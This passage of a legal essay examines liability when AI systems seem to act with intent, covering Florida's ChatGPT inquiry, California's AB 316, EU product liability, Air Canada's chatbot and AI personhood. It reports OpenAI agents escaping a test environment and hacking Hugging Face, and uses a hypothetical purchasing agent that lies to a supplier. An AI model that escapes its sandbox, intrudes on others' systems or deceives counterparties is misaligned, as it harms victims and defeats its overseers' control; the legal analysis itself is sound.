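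Strict liability can't replace the fiction everywhere. Punitive damages usually require intentional or similarly serious wrongdoing, and many statutes apply only to someone who acted "knowingly". Only a legislature can change those words, so a court might be tempted to attribute knowledge to the software, much as the Court of Exchequer pretended that private creditors owed the king money. This is risky where the statute creates a crime.

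### Florida's question about ChatGPT

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). In Florida, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who carries it out. Newsday reported that Uthmeier acknowledged ChatGPT is not a person but said his office still had a duty to look for criminal culpability. OpenAI denied any responsibility (Fortune, 2026).

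According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), investigators say the accused man asked ChatGPT about firearms, ammunition, and when and where the campus would be busy. Imagining a person in ChatGPT's place doesn't settle whether that person would be guilty, because aiding a crime normally requires an intention to help it happen. A librarian who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest has not aided a murder, but a friend who knows why he is asking and wants to help may have. To apply the same test to ChatGPT, someone would have to establish what it represented about the user's plans and whether helping with them was in any sense its goal.

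Even if ChatGPT counted as an accomplice, it wouldn't follow that OpenAI was guilty. Respondeat superior normally requires an intent to benefit the company, and an employee who helped a customer plan a murder would be unlikely to have that intent. A court that ignored this requirement could convict a company of murder even though no human at the company knew of the plan.

The prosecutors' subpoenas suggest a more conventional inquiry. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for lists of its managers and of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Such records could show that particular people knew of a serious danger and ignored it. That would be real recklessness, and a prosecutor who could prove it wouldn't need to imagine a human in ChatGPT's place.

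In September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would allow criminal penalties against companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. It could cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the system. The Capitolist reported that his office had not specified what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. If they had to prove none, a company that only distributed a model could be convicted because a stranger had used it to plan a burglary. The criminal investigation was still open when Uthmeier announced the proposal, which the legislature is unlikely to consider before March 2027, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

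OpenAI also faces civil claims. Florida sued the company and its chief executive in June, alleging that they had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, and a survivor of the shooting sued in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. Florida's misrepresentation claim concerns what OpenAI said about its product, so the state can pursue it without showing that ChatGPT intended anything.

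American law already convicts companies for crimes that employees commit against orders, as it did the hotel company whose buyer threatened a supplier. At least one person is guilty in such cases, but there might be none if a court attributed a software system's criminal intent to a company. The result would be worse if the principal were an individual. Suppose a shopkeeper working alone uses the purchasing agent, and it sends a false quote that she never sees. Criminal law rarely convicts an individual employer of a serious offence just because an employee committed it, so if a human clerk had lied without her knowledge, she would probably have been innocent of fraud. Attributing the software's intent to her would make her guilty. Treating software and clerks alike is therefore a reason not to convict her, though it is a good reason to make her repay the supplier.

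## How the system's supposed intent can shield its owner

A finding that the purchasing agent knew its quote was false could also help the wholesaler. Its lawyer can argue that if the software formed its own plan to deceive, the company was no more involved than an employer whose clerk commits fraud on his own time.

The system's supposed intent could serve as a liability shield, meaning any argument or arrangement that lets someone avoid liability they would otherwise bear. An owner might argue that the system's decision broke the causal link between the owner's conduct and the harm, or that the system is a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The owner could go further and ensure that claimants can sue only the system, or a company the system runs, and leave that defendant with very little money. In the examples below, the supplier sold 1,000 cases at eight dollars instead of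 ten, so it lost $2,000.

### When a decision breaks the chain

A supplier who can't prove fraud may sue the wholesaler for negligence, but must then show that the wholesaler's carelessness caused the loss. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the carelessness, and then whether the two are closely enough connected. An unexpected event in between, often another person's deliberate wrong, can break the connection. American lawyers call this a superseding cause. If a garage leaves a customer's car unlocked and a thief takes it, the garage may have to pay for the car, but it is very unlikely to have to compensate a bank that the thief uses the car to rob a week later.

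Here the software's supposed intent helps the wholesaler. Software that decides to lie looks more like the thief than like a faulty scale, which nobody would treat as a new cause because nobody thinks it decides to cheat. The better the supplier proves that the lie was deliberate, the more plausible the wholesaler's argument becomes.

However, a deliberate or reckless act doesn't normally break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against it. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a radio station had offered money to the first listener who found its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, and the driver was killed. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had foreseeably encouraged reckless driving. A wholesaler that tells its software only to cut costs is in a similar position,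 now that Andon Labs's tests have shown how such software can behave.

The wholesaler would have a better argument if the agent did something bizarre. Breaking into the supplier's computers to edit the price list would have been a good example until AI agents recently broke into other companies' computers.

Nobody appeared to have used the defence in California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for the state's legislature. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of it succeeding, although the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it.

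### California's ban on the defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred anyone in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" the AI at issue from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, Assembly Bill 316, in October 2025, after the Assembly had approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) defines AI broadly enough to cover search engines and social media algorithms as well as agents.

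Utah had passed a narrower rule in 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection statutes cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the offending statement.

Two technology trade groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed the Californian bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it restricted defendants' arguments before anyone had worked out how to divide liability between the developer of a model, the business that builds a product on it, and the user. TechNet feared that the bill would amount to strict liability, because companies could no longer raise foreseeability, careful design or mistakes by users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill did not change the grounds of liability and only removed a theoretical defence that was unlikely to work.

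TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower objection. They accepted the bill's aim but worried that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The legislature largely gave them what they wanted. The final version preserves every other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and lets a defendant show the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

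This answers the charge of strict liability, but it narrows the ban. The wholesaler may not argue that the software lied on its own, so a competent lawyer will argue instead that nobody could have foreseen the lie, which is still allowed. An earlier committee analysis described the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that the AI acted unforeseeably, but the enacted text doesn't go that far.

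One sensible reading of the two halves together is that the wholesaler may show what it tested and how unusual the lie was, but may not argue that the software's choice broke the chain of causation merely because the software made it. On this reading, the ban rules out the comparison with the thief and leaves the rest of negligence law unchanged.

The ban could still increase what the supplier recovers. Suppose jurors think the software was 60 per cent at fault, the wholesaler 30 per cent, and the supplier 10 per cent for believing the quote without checking it. If the law let jurors assign fault to the software, and each party paid only its own share, the supplier would recover $600 from the wholesaler. If jurors have to leave the software out and scale up the other shares in proportion, the wholesaler's share is 75 per cent and the supplier recovers $1,500. If they add the software's whole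 share to the wholesaler's, the supplier recovers $1,800. But if the wholesaler was careful, the supplier recovers nothing in negligence, with or without the ban.

California's ban does not help much with fraud, because the wholesaler can still use its best argument, that none of its staff knew the quote was false. This denies something the supplier has to prove, and the Senate Judiciary Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The banned argument, which blames the software's autonomy, has no known successes. The Assembly committee asked how fraud and defamation would work when the false statement comes from an AI system, but did not answer.

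### The Hugging Face lawsuits

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the nonprofit's founder wanted to ensure the law could trace such harms to a responsible human or company.

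The nonprofit relies on the new section to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit says in its complaint that about 700 agents took part, and that some wrote in their reasoning that their actions were "out of scope and unethical". If a human hacker had written this, it would be strong evidence of guilt.

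But the claim requires that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone or something to access them. The new section doesn't attribute the agents' knowledge to the company, so the nonprofit also alleges that OpenAI's staff or officers knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. The order of events may be the best evidence for this. According to the complaint, agents took control of an internal software tool on 26 June, and OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. If the people who restarted the tests knew why the tool had been offline, it would be hard to call the attack a complete surprise.

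The nonprofit also faces difficulty because it was not the victim. It says its staff lost dozens of hours of other work to the incident, and it is asking for court orders, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could win a criminal case. He says that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". This seems right for a crime that requires intent, unless a particular person at the company had it. In the same report, Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares the developers to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner never wanted the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew that it could. That is an argument about negligence or recklessness,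 which doesn't depend on the tiger's intent.

California's attorney general made a similar argument when the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be a fair complaint about being singled out, but labs can foresee a problem they all face.

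No court seems to have ruled on the new section yet. The nonprofit's case may be the first to show how much it adds.

### Unexpected behaviour under European law

The European Union has dealt with unpredictable software mainly through product liability. Its new directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning when they decide whether the product was defective.

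A developer can't avoid liability just by showing that its system learned the harmful behavior after the sale. In most cases, it can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative instead.

None of this would let the supplier recover its $2,000. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for losses that result from death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The supplier is a company, and it lost the money by agreeing to a bad price because of a lie.

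The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, might also have helped. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did, which would have weakened the argument that the system broke the chain of causation. The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and the formal notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal that October. A European supplier would now have to rely on national law.

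### Air Canada's chatbot

The claim that a system is responsible for its own actions is best known from a dispute over an airline ticket. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction later. Another page of the website gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

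In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided in Moffatt's favour. It awarded him C$650.88, or C$812.02 in total, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

According to the tribunal member, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. He summarized this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often attribute those words to the airline, but he introduced them with "In effect, Air Canada suggests". He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

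The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a separate entity. An airline is liable when a ticket clerk carelessly gives a customer the wrong fare, even though the clerk is a separate legal person. So treating the system as separate protects its owner only if the owner can also deny that the system was acting on its behalf. The wholesaler can hardly deny this, because its purchasing agent wrote to the supplier in the wholesaler's name about the wholesaler's own order.

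The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of rogue AI systems would claim that the systems had acted outside the scope of their duties. An employer can sometimes make this claim about a clerk who was pursuing private business. But the purchasing agent has no private business, and it lied to get the discount the wholesaler had asked for. A company rule against lying might not help either, just as Hilton's orders to its buyer did not protect the hotel company from liability.

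Moffatt's case is of limited help to the supplier. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, not that companies are always liable for what their chatbots say. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the tribunal gave little explanation of how the airline had failed, partly because the airline provided no information about the chatbot. A company with good records of its testing might do better. The tribunal also based the duty of care on the relationship between a service provider and a consumer, and a court may be reluctant to find the same duty between two businesses negotiating a price. If the supplier overcame both obstacles, it could recover the full $2,000 without proving that anyone, or any software, intended to deceive it.

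An American appeals court had reached a similar result to the Canadian one in 1972, when it held an insurance company to a policy that its computer had renewed. The court wrote that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault."

### A tool in whose hands

Courts can avoid the claim that software is separate from its owner by calling it a tool, but they still have to decide who was using it. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued the company in November 2025 under the federal hacking statute. A district court barred the assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order in August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

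The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). The person who accessed Amazon was therefore the user, whose own browser had sent the requests. Perplexity's servers had never communicated with Amazon's.

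In this case, denying that the software was a person protected the company that made it. The wholesaler is the obvious user in the purchasing case, so the same reasoning would shift responsibility from the developer to the wholesaler. It would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI both made and ran the agents. The judges limited their ruling, writing that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

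### Electronic persons

A legislature could make the claim of separateness true by turning AI systems into legal persons. The American law professor Lawrence Solum considered this in 1992, using the example of an AI trustee that manages money for somebody else. One objection is that such a trustee couldn't compensate anyone if it broke its duties. Solum answered that it could carry insurance, as human trustees do.

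In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for repairing the damage they cause. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for victims, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, and by October 2020 the Parliament had abandoned the idea.

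Legal personhood for AI systems still has defenders. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, supports it as a practical way to deal with responsibility gaps. The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a model from Roman law, under which a master could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. People who traded with the slave could normally claim against the master only up to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would let an AI system trade in the same way while limiting what its owner could lose.

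Under another Roman rule, a master who had profited from his slave's deal was also liable for the amount of his profit. If the wholesaler had put only $500 into the purchasing agent's fund, the supplier would recover $500 under the first rule alone, but the whole $2,000 under both rules, because the wholesaler saved that much by paying the lower price.

In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood. They accept that a legislature can make anything a legal person, including an AI system. But they think that people would use such systems to protect themselves from liability, and that victims would have nobody worth suing. They give the example of the International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English judges held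 that its creditors could not collect from the governments, because the Council was a legal person.

A compulsory fund or insurance policy is a reasonable reply to this, as long as it is large enough. But insurance fits badly with machine intent, because liability policies generally don't cover harm that the insured causes on purpose, a rule that California has put in a statute. If the purchasing agent were a legal person with its own policy, and the supplier proved that the agent had lied, the insurer could refuse to pay. The supplier would do better to prove an honest mistake. If the wholesaler held the policy and was liable only for its agent's wrong, the insurer would find it harder to refuse, because the wholesaler itself had not intended any harm.

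Gervais and Nay conclude that attribution serves the same practical purpose as legal personhood. This seems right in the purchasing case because the wholesaler is easy to find and can afford to pay.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. All three laws also deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural environment. Bills introduced in Ohio and Missouri in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, forbidding them to own property or serve as company directors, and making their owners or users responsible for any harm the systems cause.

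A law that only bans personhood for software stops an owner from naming the software as a separate defendant. It doesn't settle who is liable instead, so the supplier in Idaho would still have to prove fraud or negligence against the wholesaler. It also doesn't prevent a court from attributing an intention to software for one limited purpose, or stop companies, which are already legal persons, from letting software make their decisions.

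### Companies that software runs

Shareholders of a company normally risk only the money they put into it. This limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they don't control, but it also means somebody else bears the loss when the company can't pay. A lender can protect itself by asking for security or charging a higher rate of interest, but the victim of a lie had no chance to do either.

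Suppose the wholesaler sets up a subsidiary to buy its soft drinks. It gives the subsidiary $15,000, lets the purchasing agent run it, and buys the drinks from it at cost. In the first year the agent lies to many suppliers about orders for 100,000 cases in total, saving $2 a case. The suppliers lose $200,000, which the wholesaler gains. If all of them win judgments against the subsidiary and share its money in proportion to their losses, the supplier with a $2,000 claim recovers the following amounts:

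| Situation | Money available | What the supplier recovers |
|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary has only its original money | $15,000 | $150 |
| It also has $50,000 of insurance | $65,000 | $650 |
| It has the insurance, but the insurer won't cover a deliberate lie | $15,000 | $150 |
| A court makes the parent pay the subsidiary's debts | $200,000 or more | $2,000 |
| The subsidiary had kept the savings for itself | $215,000 | $2,000 |

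California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't stop a parent company from blaming its subsidiary, because the parent can do so without mentioning the software's autonomy. The subsidiary is also plainly an "entity", so the parent may present evidence of the subsidiary's fault.

A court can make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In California, a claimant must show that the company and its owner were not really separate, and that it would be unjust to treat them as if they were. Mingled bank accounts and far too little capital count as evidence. But courts don't pierce the veil just because a company is poor. In Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. A man badly injured by one of the cabs sued the owner. New York's highest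 court held that a company's small assets and low insurance were not enough to make its owner pay, and that any requirement for more insurance should come from the legislature.

The law professor Robert Thompson surveyed about 1,600 American decisions in 1991 and found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them. People who litigate such a claim to a decision probably have better cases than most, so an ordinary creditor's chance of success is probably lower.

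The purchasing subsidiary looks like a good candidate for veil piercing. It has no staff, it passes all its savings to its parent, and the parent can change its goals by editing a sentence. But the parent could give up that control. If it gave the software a broad aim and left its own managers no way to interfere, it could argue that the subsidiary made its own decisions. The software's supposed intent would then shield the parent again, because the more the software seems to have a will of its own, the less the parent seems to control the subsidiary.

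A judge should not be persuaded, because the parent chose the arrangement and took the profit. The suppliers may not need to pierce the veil. When a company that can't pay its debts transfers assets for much less than they are worth, American law lets its creditors recover them. A subsidiary that sells $1 million of drinks for $800,000 may have made such a transfer. The suppliers could also sue the parent for its own carelessness in setting up the scheme.

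The owner might try to leave the system in control of a company that has no members. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could do this under the rules that many American states use for limited liability companies. The founder writes an agreement that binds the company to follow a program's decisions, then resigns, leaving the company with no members. A company normally dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern argued that the founder's agreement could override this rule. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept it, and no reported case seems to have tested the idea. It wouldn't work for a Delaware corporation, whose directors must all be human, or for a British company, which needs at least one human director.

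Arbel and colleagues propose A-corps, companies run by software, partly so that claimants can connect an AI system's act to a human owner. An A-corp with valuable assets would also have something to lose in a lawsuit, but if its owner regularly took the profits out, it would be in the same position as the purchasing subsidiary. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register of AI agents, with limited liability as an incentive to register and veil-piercing to catch abuse. The register would help claimants find out whom to sue. But courts are unwilling to pierce the veil merely because a company is poor, so limited liability seems a dangerous incentive unless registered agents must also have enough money or insurance to pay claims.

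### People the law can find

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that debates about AI personhood focus on the wrong thing. Her 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, covers two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers, all of which have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. A Hindu idol can own land, for example, but a human manages it and can be dismissed for stealing. Two people represent New Zealand's Whanganui River.

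On this view, personhood did not make these arrangements accountable. If software became a person without such a human, Rajagopalan writes, the law would have "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation". A caption is the heading that names the parties to a lawsuit. The supplier could name the purchasing agent in the caption and win, but would still have nobody to collect from and no way to stop the lies.

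Insurance could give the supplier somebody to collect from, but only if somebody buys the policy, keeps paying for it, and tells the insurer the truth about how the software behaves. If a person or an ordinary company does all this, the supplier could sue them directly.

Rajagopalan sorts AI agents by who develops and deploys them. One firm may do both, two known firms may each do one, or nobody may be able to identify either a developer or a deployer. She tests five kinds of liability, from negligence to strict liability, and finds that all of them fail in the last situation because there is no one to hold responsible. The wholesaler and its developer are both known, so the supplier doesn't face this problem. But if the messages had come from an agent running on rented servers, paid for in cryptocurrency by someone who has since vanished, the supplier would recover nothing even with perfect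 proof of the lie.

For such agents she borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. Her rules would require registration, identification, verification, proof of financial responsibility, records kept throughout the agent's life, and a way to suspend it. They seem easier to enforce against businesses with a reputation to protect than against anonymous fraudsters, who won't register. Banks and online marketplaces could still refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would make those agents much less useful.

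The financial responsibility requirement would also deal with the underfunded subsidiary. An American haulage company that carries ordinary freight between states in large lorries must have at least $750,000 of liability cover, however little money it has. In the example above, $200,000 of cover would have paid all the deceived suppliers in full if the policy covered deliberate lies by the software.
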